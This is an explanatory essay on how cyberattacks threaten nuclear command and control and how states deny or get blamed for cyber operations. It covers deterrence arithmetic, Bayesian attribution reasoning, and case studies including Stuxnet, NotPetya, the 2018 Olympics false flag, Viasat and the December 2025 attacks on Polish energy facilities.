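# Cyberattacks, deniability and nuclear deterrence

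## What are cyberattacks, nuclear deterrence and nuclear command and control?

A cyber operation is any action by a state or group inside another party's computers or networks. It counts as a cyberattack when it disrupts, alters or destroys data, machines or services, and as spying when it only collects information. Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Their nuclear command and control systems, which warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces, increasingly depend on digital technology. An intruder inside those systems might learn how an enemy plans to fight a nuclear war or, at least in principle, keep the enemy from fighting one.

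Cyberattacks and nuclear deterrence are hard to combine because a nuclear threat deters only if the other side knows about it, while an intrusion usually stays useful only while it remains hidden. The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, treats this difference as a danger in itself, because operations that rely on deception undermine a deterrent that relies on openness. The secrecy that lets a state deny an attack can also leave a nuclear-armed rival unsure whether its weapons would still work.

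### How a cyber operation works

A cyber operation usually starts with the search for a weakness, such as a flaw in a program, a carelessly configured device, or an employee who can be tricked. The attacker then uses an exploit, meaning code or a technique that takes advantage of that weakness, to get into the system, where it can read files or run commands. An exploit usually stops working once the owner repairs the flaw, so attackers keep the good ones secret.

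The intruder then stays hidden for a long time, looking for other ways in case the owner closes the first one, moving from machine to machine and studying how the target operates. Lindsay contrasts this patience with the popular picture of attacks at the speed of electrons. He notes that almost every operation needs custom engineering for its target and a great deal of intelligence beforehand, sometimes from human agents.

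Spies and attackers both need to exploit a weakness in a computer system, gain access and stay hidden. They differ only in what they do next, when a spy copies information and an attacker triggers a payload, the part of the code that does the damage. If a state's engineers find a foreign intruder in a computer that processes data from early-warning radars, they may not know whether the intruder is spying on the radars' capabilities or preparing to blind them on the first day of a war. A destructive payload would reveal preparations for an attack, but an attacker has good reason to install it late. Even the intruder's government may not have decided whether to attack. Lindsay points out that states have incentives to enter an enemy's nuclear command systems for intelligence in peacetime and to attack the weapons in wartime, and one intrusion can serve both purposes.

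The effects of cyber weapons are also much less certain than those of nuclear weapons. A government can test a warhead design on a range or in simulation and then trust every copy. A cyber payload built for a unique system may get its first full trial on the day it is used, and the victim can often repair the damage. Lindsay wrote in 2019 that it was hard to overstate the difficulty of gaining remote access to nuclear command systems and controlling them covertly.

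### Deterrence and the fear of losing the weapons

Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, define nuclear deterrence as preventing attack by ensuring that any aggressor faces unacceptable retaliation. The enemy has to believe that it will be punished if it crosses a certain line, and that it won't be punished otherwise, or it gains nothing by holding back.

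A threat to retaliate is a weak deterrent if a surprise attack could destroy the weapons first. A state that could still retaliate after an attack has a second-strike capability. States usually get one by spreading their weapons out and carrying them in different ways. The United States keeps its nuclear weapons on missiles in silos, on submarines and on bombers, so destroying them all would take several different kinds of attack at once.

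American planners have a formula for the chance that a weapon reaches its target, which appears in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters:

probability of arrival = weapon reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability of penetrating defences

Prelaunch survivability is the chance that a weapon survives an enemy strike. Suppose an arsenal has 100 warheads, each with a reliability of 0.9 and a 0.9 chance of getting past the defences. If the owner fires before any enemy strike, about 81 arrive. If the enemy strikes first and destroys nine warheads in ten, about 8 arrive, which would still be a catastrophe for any country and may well be enough to deter. If the enemy destroys 99 in 100, the expected number of arriving warheads falls below one.

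The formula has no separate term for whether the order to fire gets through. If no order reaches the forces, the result is zero, however many weapons survive. This is why some analysts worry that a cyberattack on the command system could disarm a country without damaging any missiles.

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons and their command system rather than its cities. The handbook lists missile silos, bomber and submarine bases, and command centres among the typical targets. A disarming first strike is a counterforce attack large enough that the enemy can no longer retaliate with nuclear weapons.

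Fear of a disarming strike gives a state a reason to use its weapons early. In the example above, a leader who waits may end up with one warhead or none, while a leader who fires first has 81 that arrive. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) explain how a state may decide to move first if it expects the first mover to wreck its ability to respond. They quote Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US secretary of defence, warning that the superpowers could grow so afraid for their command systems that they would take seriously the need to strike first.

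A vulnerable arsenal is not enough to make this reasoning work, though. Firing first invites retaliation with whatever weapons the enemy has left, so it should appeal only to a leader who thinks that the enemy will attack anyway, or that a nuclear strike would frighten the enemy into stopping. A weak state in a crisis is most likely to think so. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) gives the example of North Korea, whose 2022 law on nuclear forces threatens preemptive war if its leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is on the horizon.

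Frightened governments can also put their forces on alert, automate part of the launch process, or predelegate, which means giving subordinates authority in advance to launch under stated conditions. Each of these protects the ability to retaliate but loosens control over it. When Schneider and colleagues ran wargames with 580 players, fear about cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to launch first, but it did encourage predelegation and automation.

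### What nuclear command and control does

Nuclear command and control, often called NC3 (the third C is for communications), consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack, decide how to respond, and send or withhold launch orders. The American system is the best known to outsiders. By some estimates it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Nobody designed it as a whole. Cortino and Murphy trace it back to a line of 57 radar stations that the United States and Canada began in 1955 to watch for Soviet bombers, and the military added to it over the following decades in response to new weapons and fears. The Pentagon is now replacing many of the parts. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that upkeep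 and modernisation together will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

The system must first give warning. Satellites detect a missile's heat within minutes of launch, and ground radars track it through the middle of its flight. Staff compare the two because they rely on different physical principles, so something that causes a false reading on an infrared satellite should not cause one on a radar as well. They also confirm the data by voice with the sensor sites. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, then judges whether North America is under attack and gives that assessment to the president, the secretary of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff over an emergency conference line. Intercontinental missiles can arrive from Russia in less than thirty minutes, so the warning and the decision that follows must both fit within that time.

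Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control. Military advisers may counsel the president, but once the order is given they must transmit it and carry it out.

Command posts send that order to the silos, bombers and submarines. If an attack destroyed the main command centres, in the Pentagon and at Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska, aircraft could take over. One type serves as a flying command centre for the president. Another relays orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles. The system also has to control the forces between crises, which includes planning, training crews, maintaining the weapons and making sure nobody uses one without authority.

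Nuclear command and control must ensure that a weapon always works when the president orders its use and never goes off for any other reason. Engineers meet part of the second requirement through the design of the warhead. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the handbook, limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million in a crash, fire or similar accident. One of the locks in a modern warhead opens only when a person enters a signal that the weapon does not store. These numerical limits do not include the chance that a crew receives a false or mistaken order and carries it out correctly.

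Outside the warhead, the two demands conflict. Lindsay observes that weapons which can launch at a moment's notice, or which a machine can trigger automatically, are more likely to go off unintentionally. Weapons that are heavily safeguarded and somewhat separated from the command system are more likely to be useless in a crisis, because the enemy may destroy or disable them before anyone can release them. Governments try to balance the two demands with redundant communications, contingency plans and constant drills. An intruder could undermine either demand by blocking a real order or introducing an error that contributes to a launch.

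### Three routes to nuclear use

Schneider uses leaders' intentions to classify the ways nuclear weapons might be used. In deliberate escalation, a state chooses to use them as part of a strategy. For much of the Cold War, for example, American planners expected Soviet forces to overrun NATO quickly in a conventional war in Europe, and the United States intended to use nuclear weapons to prevent this.

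Inadvertent escalation is nuclear use that results from the unintended effects of non-nuclear actions. Suppose one side bombs or hacks a radar to protect its aircraft, but the radar also feeds the other side's nuclear warning system, an overlap specialists call entanglement. The other side may mistake the loss for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces and launch nuclear weapons. Its leader would have chosen to launch, but the attacker did not intend to force that choice. Schneider also classes false warnings and manipulated data mainly as causes of inadvertent escalation.

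Accidental use is nuclear use that no authorised leader chose, for example because a crew misunderstood an order or a safety mechanism failed. Drawing on the political scientist Scott Sagan, Schneider traces most of the danger to earlier decisions by organisations, such as keeping forces on high alert or delegating launch authority in advance.

Deliberate and inadvertent escalation could look the same from the outside. A government might launch nuclear weapons because it believes its command system is failing. The launch is deliberate escalation if the government saw the weakness and decided going first was its best strategy, and inadvertent if it misread an operation that had some other purpose.

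### *WarGames* and Reagan's directive

People have feared that somebody might hack into nuclear command and control for more than forty years. In the film *WarGames*, which opened on 3 June 1983, a teenager breaks into an American command system, thinking it is a computer game, and nearly starts a war with the Soviet Union. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next day. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was there, recalled in MEL Magazine's *Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that everyone sat in silence at the end until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen.

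On 8 June Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the same question at a White House meeting. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Vessey promised to look into it and returned a week later to tell the president that the problem was "much worse than you think". Fifteen months of memos, working groups and studies led to a directive, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

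In that directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (The White House, 1984), Reagan warned that such systems were "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access" and other forms of exploitation. He added that foreign nations already made extensive use of the technology to exploit these systems, and that terrorists and criminals could too. He created a steering group of senior officials, made the secretary of defence responsible for carrying out the policy, and gave the director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic spying service, the authority to examine government systems for weaknesses. Congress thought this gave a spy agency too much power and later passed a bill to reduce it.

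The link between the film and nuclear policy is looser than many retellings suggest. Schneider and colleagues say Reagan reviewed digital vulnerabilities in nuclear command and control. But the published text of the directive covers government computers and telecommunications in general and never mentions nuclear command by name, although the government withheld part of it. The directive also built on existing policy, replacing most of an earlier directive, PD-24, and continuing its programmes.

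The film's writers took advice from Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had long warned the Defense Department about intruders, to little effect. They also visited NORAD and met its commander, General James Hartinger. The screenwriter Lawrence Lasker remembers Hartinger complaining that the department was always pressing him to take humans out of the loop so that everything could move faster. According to Lasker, Hartinger also said that there had been some false alarms, and that he slept well because he knew he was in charge.

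## How can a state damage a target through computers and deny it?

A state that damages a target through computers can deny that an attack took place, that it was behind the attack, or that it meant to cause the damage. Suppose the pumps on a country's main gas pipeline burn out, and the country blames a neighbour. The neighbour can answer that old pumps fail, that criminals must have done it, or that its spies were only looking around the network and broke something by accident. The attacker has to prepare differently for each denial, and the victim needs different evidence to refute each one.

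Most writing about deniability concerns the sponsor's identity. In the intelligence act for the 1991 fiscal year, the US Congress defined covert action as activity to influence conditions abroad in which the American role "is not intended to be apparent or acknowledged publicly". *A Matter of Trust* (Warner, 2019), an article in the CIA's journal, contrasts this with clandestine activity, where both the act and its effects are supposed to stay hidden. Sabotage that passes for an accident falls somewhere between the two, because people can see the damage, such as burnt-out pumps, without recognising it as an attack.

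### Accidents and unintended damage

An attacker who wants to avoid an investigation can make the damage look like ordinary wear. An engineer whose machines break every so often will probably suspect a bad batch of parts before a foreign government. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malicious code that stressed the components of Iran's uranium centrifuges over months or even years until they broke down. Researchers discovered the main version in July 2010 and later found that early versions had been in circulation since November 2005.

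Owners also investigate selectively. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how a company or government agency may ignore an intrusion that did no obvious damage, or look into only part of it. An attacker can take advantage of this by keeping the damage small and slow, although that limits what the attack can achieve.

Damage this subtle also takes a lot of preparation. The makers of Stuxnet needed details about the machines that were hard to get, and would have had to test the code on centrifuges of the same model. Rid and Buchanan think few governments and no private group could have done this. The skill needed to hide the attack therefore narrowed the list of suspects once researchers found the code.

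An attacker who can no longer deny an intrusion can still deny that it intended the damage. Rid and Buchanan point out that intended and actual damage can differ in either direction. Spies may break something while exploring an unfamiliar network, and saboteurs may fail to cause the damage they planned. A minor power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or an accident during reconnaissance. Technical evidence seldom settles which, because the code used to enter a system rarely reveals the motive. This denial is hard to disprove, but it requires the accused government to admit that it was inside the network.

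### Hiding the sponsor

A state can hide its role in an attack by using a proxy, a group that acts for the state without formally belonging to it, such as a criminal gang. Investigators who identify the gang still have to show that a government gave the order. Rid and Buchanan illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical about the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which disabled 30,000 workstations. If Saudi investigators had found that the group claiming responsibility was a handful of Shia activists living in Saudi Arabia, officials in the mostly Sunni country might have been tempted to assume that Iran had directed them, even if the evidence did not support it.

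Proxies also offer states legal advantages. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, notes that few rules of international law are directed at non-state actors, and that some describe proxies as working in a "normative safe zone". It counts this among Russia's reasons for using them. *Honing Cyber Attribution* adds that gaps in the law, together with the difficulty of detecting who gave the order, may make it harder to bring the sponsoring state to justice. But the sponsor gives up some control, since a gang may do more damage than the sponsor wanted or talk about the attack afterwards.

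Attackers can also make themselves harder to identify by using tools that other people use. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, points out that the same disk-wiping tool turned up in the Saudi Aramco attack, which most investigators blamed on Iran, and in the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea. An exploit reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency appeared in two large attacks in 2017, one attributed to North Korea and the other to Russia. Attackers may also share tools without meaning to deceive, because buying or borrowing a tool is quicker than writing one. A common tool is weak evidence of who used it, but rare code can help identify its makers. Researchers were fairly sure that the people behind Stuxnet had also written a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared important modules that were not widely available.

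A false flag goes further by making someone else look responsible. Tim Maurer, then at the Carnegie Endowment, said the term should apply only when the attacker poses as a real actor. Inventing a hacker hides the attacker, but posing as a real group or country may cause the victim to retaliate against it. The simplest version is a false claim of responsibility. For example, a supposed Islamic State group claimed the 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde, but French intelligence soon suspected Russian hackers.

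Attackers can also plant false evidence. They may leave comments in a foreign language in their code, set up their computers as if for users in another country, or work through hacked servers elsewhere. These tricks can backfire. North Korean hackers once put Russian comments in their code, and native speakers quickly noticed the mistakes. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that a successful false flag takes more skill than people assume and that surprisingly few are known. The known cases, however, exclude any that were never detected.

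Finally, a government can refuse to comment. The CIA neither confirms nor denies its activities, and British ministers take the same line on intelligence and special forces, though Tony Blair, then prime minister, joked in 2006: "We never comment on intelligence matters . . . except when we want to, obviously." A government that refuses to comment cannot be caught in a lie, but this works only if the government does it consistently. Alexandra Perina, a former State Department lawyer, observed that denials weaken the policy. Once a government denies the operations it had nothing to do with, people begin to take its silence about the others as a confession.

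### How investigators work out who did it

Attribution means judging who carried out an operation and who ordered it. Rid and Buchanan describe it as a way of reducing uncertainty through work at three levels, not as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Technical analysts establish how the intruders got in and what their code did. Operational analysts combine this with other intelligence and the political background to build competing explanations. At the strategic level, senior officials judge who was responsible and why, and decide how to respond. Analysts are usually less certain about motives than about code, so officials may be sure how an attack caused damage long before they are sure who ordered it.

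The technical clues come largely from hackers' habits and carelessness. Hackers reuse servers to save money, and they work regular hours. When the United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, prosecutors said their control servers were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, matching business hours in Shanghai. Working hours and language settings are easy to fake, so investigators use them mostly to support conclusions based on other evidence.

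The evidence that identifies an attacker often comes from outside the hacked network. In 1998 American officials discovered intruders in the computers of the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies, in a case they called Moonlight Maze. The FBI was overwhelmed at first. A military task force then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which it checked for recently installed communications equipment. From this evidence, investigators attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Private companies can also trace hackers using public information. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike linked a hacker's online nickname to a real person, found his photo albums, and used the buildings and military hats in the pictures to place him at the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai.

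Politics affects every stage of attribution. The amount of damage largely determines how much a government spends on finding the culprit, and its leaders decide how much certainty they need before they act. Analysts may also be inclined to find what their superiors expect. Rid and Buchanan want senior officials to press for alternative explanations and, if the stakes are high enough, to have a separate team repeat the investigation. The work remains slow but often succeeds. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that, contrary to conventional wisdom, investigators have attributed much of the significant activity.

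### An example with numbers

Suppose the owners of the burnt-out pumps suspect three states. Before looking at the code, investigators put the probability at 60% for state A, a long-standing enemy, and 20% each for B and C. They then find a clue, such as a piece of code that A's hackers have used before. They estimate that the clue would turn up with probability 0.8 if A did it, and 0.2 if B or C did. Bayes' rule gives the new probability for A:

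(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 86%

Suppose that C has a copy of A's code and wants A to be blamed. If C did it, the clue would turn up with probability 0.6 rather than 0.2. The probability that A did it then rises only to 0.48 / 0.64, or 75%, and the probability that C did it falls from 20% to 19%. If the investigators had overlooked the possibility of a plant, they would have lowered C's probability to 7%.

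A second clue of the same kind may add nothing. Suppose that A would leave each clue with probability 0.8, independently, while C would plant both at once with probability 0.6. The second clue then leaves suspicion of A unchanged at 75%. Ten clues planted by the same forger are little more evidence than one. An intercepted phone call between A's officials is stronger evidence if C could not easily fake it. If such a call has a probability of 0.5 when A is responsible and 0.05 otherwise, it raises suspicion of A from 75% to 97%.

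| What the investigators have | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clue yet | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| One clue that nobody could plant | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| One clue that C could have planted | 75% | 6% | 19% |
| Two clues that C could have planted together | 75% | 2% | 23% |
| One clue that C could have planted, plus the intercepted call | 97% | 1% | 2% |

Real investigators don't have numbers this precise, and much of their disagreement is about what the numbers should be. The example also leaves out proxies, who add another uncertain step. If investigators are 86% sure that a gang based in A carried out the attack, and 70% sure that A's government ordered it if the gang did, they are only about 60% sure that the government was responsible.

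### Why victims keep their evidence secret

The intercepted call convinces the investigators, but the victim may be unable to use it in public. If the victim publishes it, A's officials will learn that someone is listening and change how they communicate. The victim may need the same source for warning of the next attack.

The Cipher Brief gives two examples of such access. In 2010, the National Security Agency reportedly broke into the Chinese networks that connect North Korea to the internet, which probably explains why Washington blamed Pyongyang for the Sony attack so quickly. Dutch intelligence reportedly got into the network of a Moscow university where Russian spies were working, and used the corridor's security cameras to watch them come and go. Neither government could easily have shown the public what it knew without risking that access.

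This gives an attacker a reason to plant false evidence even if it would not fool an intelligence service. Robert Dannenberg, a former CIA division chief, told the site that false flags generally don't deceive the services for long and mostly serve to confuse the public. An elected government that cannot show its evidence may struggle to win support for a response, especially from allies who would share the risks.

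Rid and Buchanan accept that publishing intelligence can harm sources and methods, but think officials withhold too much. They argue that more detail makes an accusation more believable, improves the attribution itself, and helps other potential victims defend themselves. Their case is strongest for technical evidence, because publishing it reveals less than publishing information from a human source or a tapped phone. But the attacker also reads what the victim publishes and may avoid the same mistakes next time.

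### Does plausible deniability exist?

Plausible deniability means that a sponsor's denial could reasonably be believed. The idea is usually traced to a 1948 directive in which the US National Security Council called for covert operations to be planned so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if they were uncovered.

The historians Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue in *Grey is the new black* that plausible deniability barely existed even in the Cold War. A book published in 1953 described the CIA's covert programme in Europe. American newspapers reported on the training of Cuban exiles before they landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, knew who was running Britain's secret campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the 1960s, and sent them a Christmas card.

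Cormac and Aldrich distinguish between whether people can see who is responsible for an operation and whether its sponsor admits it. British officials drew much the same line in 1964. They called an operation untraceable if people would at most suspect the government's involvement and could not prove it. They called it merely deniable if some evidence showed that the government had probably been involved, but ministers thought they could still get away with denying it in Parliament or at the United Nations. Cormac and Aldrich call this second condition implausible deniability, meaning that the sponsor denies an act that most observers are confident it committed.

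A denial that nobody believes can still be useful because it lets a government show an enemy that it is willing to act without forcing the enemy to respond. The political scientist Austin Carson found that rival powers in the Cold War sometimes knew about each other's secret fighting and kept quiet about it, because publicity would have created pressure to escalate. Cormac and Aldrich think the lack of official acknowledgement also helped to defuse a crisis in February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria. But they warn that rumour and ambiguity may increase tension in the long run and make operations harder to control.

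They acknowledge an obvious gap in their evidence, which is that historians can only count the operations they know about, and a perfectly deniable operation would not be among them. Many of their examples were also too large to hide for long, with secret armies of up to 40,000 people. Warner thinks that covert action has always had to stay small to stay secret, and that the internet relaxes this limit by letting states act anonymously against large numbers of people at little cost. He also holds that deniability has to last only for a crucial period, so an operation can be exposed later and still have been deniable for long enough. If the pipeline failed on the eve of an invasion, a denial that held up for a week might be all the attacker needed.

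Denial may protect the state from other countries, or it may protect the leader from voters, legislators and courts at home. The political scientist Gregory Treverton, who worked on the US Senate's investigation of the CIA in the 1970s, wrote that early covert action was meant to let Washington argue plausibly that it, "and failing that, at least the President, had not been involved". A leader can therefore still deny involvement after the state no longer can. A government caught attacking a pipeline can blame a rogue unit, and only a few subordinates may know whether that is true. But to keep that excuse available, the leader has to give vague orders or stay out of the details, which makes it more likely that the unit really goes rogue.

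American presidents lost much of this protection when Congress began requiring them to report covert actions. In 2018 Congress affirmed that clandestine military operations in cyberspace could count as traditional military activity, which frees them from the rules for covert action.

The victim decides whether a denial is good enough, and the example of the three states suggests why this is bad for states that are already suspected. If A hid its tracks so well that the clue was no more likely to appear after its own attack than after anyone else's, the investigators would still be 60% sure that A did it, because they were 60% sure before they found the clue. Hiring a proxy doesn't change this unless the proxy also leaves evidence against somebody else. State B, which was never a strong suspect, gains far more from the same precautions. In the survey experiments of *Do Proxies Provide Plausible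 Deniability*, the use of proxies made only a modest difference to how American respondents judged hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors.

A state that everyone already suspects has little reason to invent an elaborate lie. It can refuse to confirm or deny the attack, which avoids a public admission and leaves its enemies wondering what else it has done. But the same suspicion makes the state easier to frame in a false-flag attack, since investigators who expect to find its code will look less hard for signs that someone else planted it.

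## Has denial protected attackers in practice?

Governments and researchers have publicly blamed a state for most of the well-known destructive cyberattacks since 2010. The accused states have denied responsibility or refused to comment, and have faced few consequences. The table compares seven attacks, six of which investigators blame on Russia, mostly on its military intelligence service, the GRU. Where the table gives two times, the later one is usually for the formal accusation by foreign governments.

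| Operation | Target and damage | Time until public blame | What the accused state said | Cost to the accused state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz; about 1,000 centrifuges | Under a year for Iranian officials; two years for detailed press reports | The United States and Israel have never acknowledged it | No sanctions; possibly Iranian attacks on American banks |
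| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Regional power companies; about 230,000 people without power for up to six hours | Days for Ukraine; four years for Britain | Russia denied it | EU sanctions on a GRU unit and US charges against its officers in 2020, for this and other attacks |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | A transmission station near Kyiv; a fifth of the city without power for about an hour | Weeks for Ukraine; three years for Britain | Russia denied it | The same sanctions and charges |
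| NotPetya, June 2017 | Ukrainian organisations, then companies worldwide; about $10 billion | Four days for Ukraine; under eight months for the United States and Britain | Russia called the accusation groundless | US sanctions in 2018, then the sanctions and charges of 2020 |
| Winter Olympics, February 2018 | The organisers' network in South Korea; about 12 hours of disruption | Two weeks for unnamed US officials; over two and a half years for formal charges | Russia denied it before the games opened | The US charges of 2020 |
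| Viasat, February 2022 | Satellite internet in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe; tens of thousands of modems | Eleven weeks for the EU, Britain and the United States | Russia denied it | Condemnation, alongside far heavier sanctions for the invasion |
| Polish energy sector, December 2025 | Controllers at more than 30 wind and solar farms; one turbine stopped | Weeks for Poland; six and a half months for the EU and Britain | Russia called the accusation baseless | Sanctions on Russian officers, hackers and companies |

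Ukraine accused Russia quickly each time, as one would expect from a country already fighting Russian-backed forces. Its allies took years to blame Russia for the blackouts, but only eleven weeks to blame it for the Viasat attack. By then they were arming Ukraine against an invasion and had little left to lose in their relations with Moscow. They may also have had better evidence about Viasat, but politics probably explains much of the difference.

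Attributing the Viasat attack took eleven weeks, which was still too late to matter. The attackers disabled the modems about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, and whatever confusion they hoped to cause among Ukrainian units had passed long before May.

The Olympics attack is the clearest test of a false flag. Its makers copied a hidden identifying mark from North Korean hackers' code into their own, and some analysts blamed North Korea at first. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky then noticed that the mark didn't match the rest of the program, so somebody must have forged it. Within about two weeks of the attack, American officials told reporters that Russia had done it and tried to frame North Korea. The trick confused the public for a short time and made Russia look worse afterwards.

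A table like this leaves out attacks that nobody has traced, such as a recent wave of hacks of refrigeration systems in European supermarkets. UA.News' *Kremlin Denies Involvement in Attacks on Refrigerators in Europe* reports that the attacks hit nearly 100 stores in at least 11 countries and spoilt millions of euros' worth of food. Two pro-Russian hacker groups claimed responsibility, but the claims soon disappeared. According to TechCentral.ie's *Russia denies involvement in cyberattacks on European supermarkets*, one specialist thought the Russian state was involved, while the security company Sekoia pointed out that hackers linked to Iran had attacked supermarkets before. No official agency in the affected countries had named a culprit. The Kremlin called the suspicion ridiculous, and for now its denial is plausible.

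### Stuxnet, which damaged one target

The makers of Stuxnet aimed it at the controllers that ran the centrifuges at Natanz. The code changed the speed of the rotors for short periods, weeks apart, and meanwhile showed the operators recordings of normal readings. It infected roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but left nearly all of them alone because the destructive part ran only if it found equipment arranged like that at Natanz. It was also set to stop spreading after a certain date.

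This care made the attack harder to deny. Richard Clarke, a former White House official responsible for counter-terrorism and cybersecurity, said the code felt as if a team of Washington lawyers had overseen it. Criminals rarely worry about harm to bystanders, so he took the precautions as a sign of an American government operation.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. In November 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad conceded only that enemies had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges. Iran had its own reasons to play the attack down, since admitting serious damage would have embarrassed the government and increased the pressure to respond.

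In June 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported in the New York Times that Stuxnet came from a joint American and Israeli programme that began under George W. Bush and continued under Barack Obama. Neither government confirmed it, but the US Justice Department investigated the leak. General James Cartwright, a former vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators about his contacts with reporters, and Obama pardoned him before he was sentenced. Governments don't usually prosecute people for leaking false information, so the investigation was itself evidence that the report was true.

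The United States nevertheless kept most of the protection a denial can offer. No country imposed sanctions on it or on Israel. From 2012 Iranian hackers flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic, and US prosecutors charged seven of them in 2016. Many American officials saw those attacks as retaliation, although new financial sanctions also gave Iran a motive. It is hard to know whether an open admission would have led to something worse, because Iran had few good ways to punish the United States in either case.

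### NotPetya, which spread far beyond its target

On 27 June 2017, hackers pushed malicious code to Ukrainian businesses through an update to a popular accounting program. The code then spread on its own between machines, partly by using an exploit reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency. It got into the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine and spread through them to computers around the world.

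The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and put its losses at up to $300 million. The American drug maker Merck lost production of a vaccine. Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, later confirmed an estimate of about $10 billion in total damage. The Russian state oil company Rosneft also reported an attack, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, cited the Russian victims as a reason not to blame Russia.

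The attackers disguised NotPetya as ordinary extortion. Victims saw a demand for $300 to recover their files, but researchers found within days that paying couldn't bring the files back. This exposed the disguise, because criminals have to return the data if they want to keep getting paid. Ukraine's security service accused Russia on 1 July.

The White House and the British government also blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. The White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history and promised international consequences. A month later the US Treasury sanctioned a handful of Russian organisations and individuals over NotPetya and other conduct, including interference in the 2016 election. In October 2020 the Justice Department charged six GRU officers over NotPetya, the Ukrainian blackouts, the Olympics attack and other operations. Russia does not extradite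 its citizens, so the charges mainly make it risky for the six to travel abroad.

NotPetya did as much damage as many military strikes but drew a weaker response. Denial may be one reason. Another is that the hackers probably did not intend most of the damage outside Ukraine, and the victims were mostly private companies that absorbed the loss or claimed on their insurance. Merck's insurers refused to pay on the grounds that NotPetya was an act of war by Russia, which led to a lawsuit over $1.4 billion. American courts rejected the insurers' argument in 2022 and 2023. They held that the policy's war exclusion applied to military action and did not cover an attack on an accounting program, even if Russia was responsible.

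### Poland, where the evidence pointed to two services

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, likened the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy. The hackers damaged equipment that lets the grid operator monitor and control the farms remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked the data-wiping code.

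Investigators soon agreed that Russia was responsible, but not on which intelligence service. The Slovak security company ESET found that the code strongly overlapped with earlier tools of Sandworm, the GRU hackers behind the Ukrainian blackouts and NotPetya. It blamed them with "medium confidence", according to TechRadar's *Researchers say Russian government hackers were behind attempted Poland power outage*. The American company Dragos reached the same view. CERT Polska instead examined the servers, routers and traffic the attackers had used, which closely matched those of a group that security companies call Static Tundra. Analysts link this group to Centre 16 of the Federal Security Service, or FSB, as The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026) explains. Static Tundra had spied on energy companies for years, but nobody had publicly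 tied it to a destructive attack before.

One finding rests on code and the other on a network of hacked machines, which is harder for hackers to copy or share. The EU and Britain sided with CERT Polska on 13 July 2026 and formally named Centre 16. Uncertainty about which Russian service was responsible did little to help Russia, because both services answer to the same president. Prime Minister Donald Tusk had already said in January that everything pointed to groups directly linked to the Russian services.

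The attackers nearly avoided blame for another attack without having to deny it, because it looked like an accident. On the same morning, hackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a second, smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people. Operators restored the plant quickly and no customers lost heat. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the plant's managers first blamed a mistake by a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time, and reported the incident only for information. They might still blame the contractor if CERT Polska hadn't known about the other attacks that day and investigated. It needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

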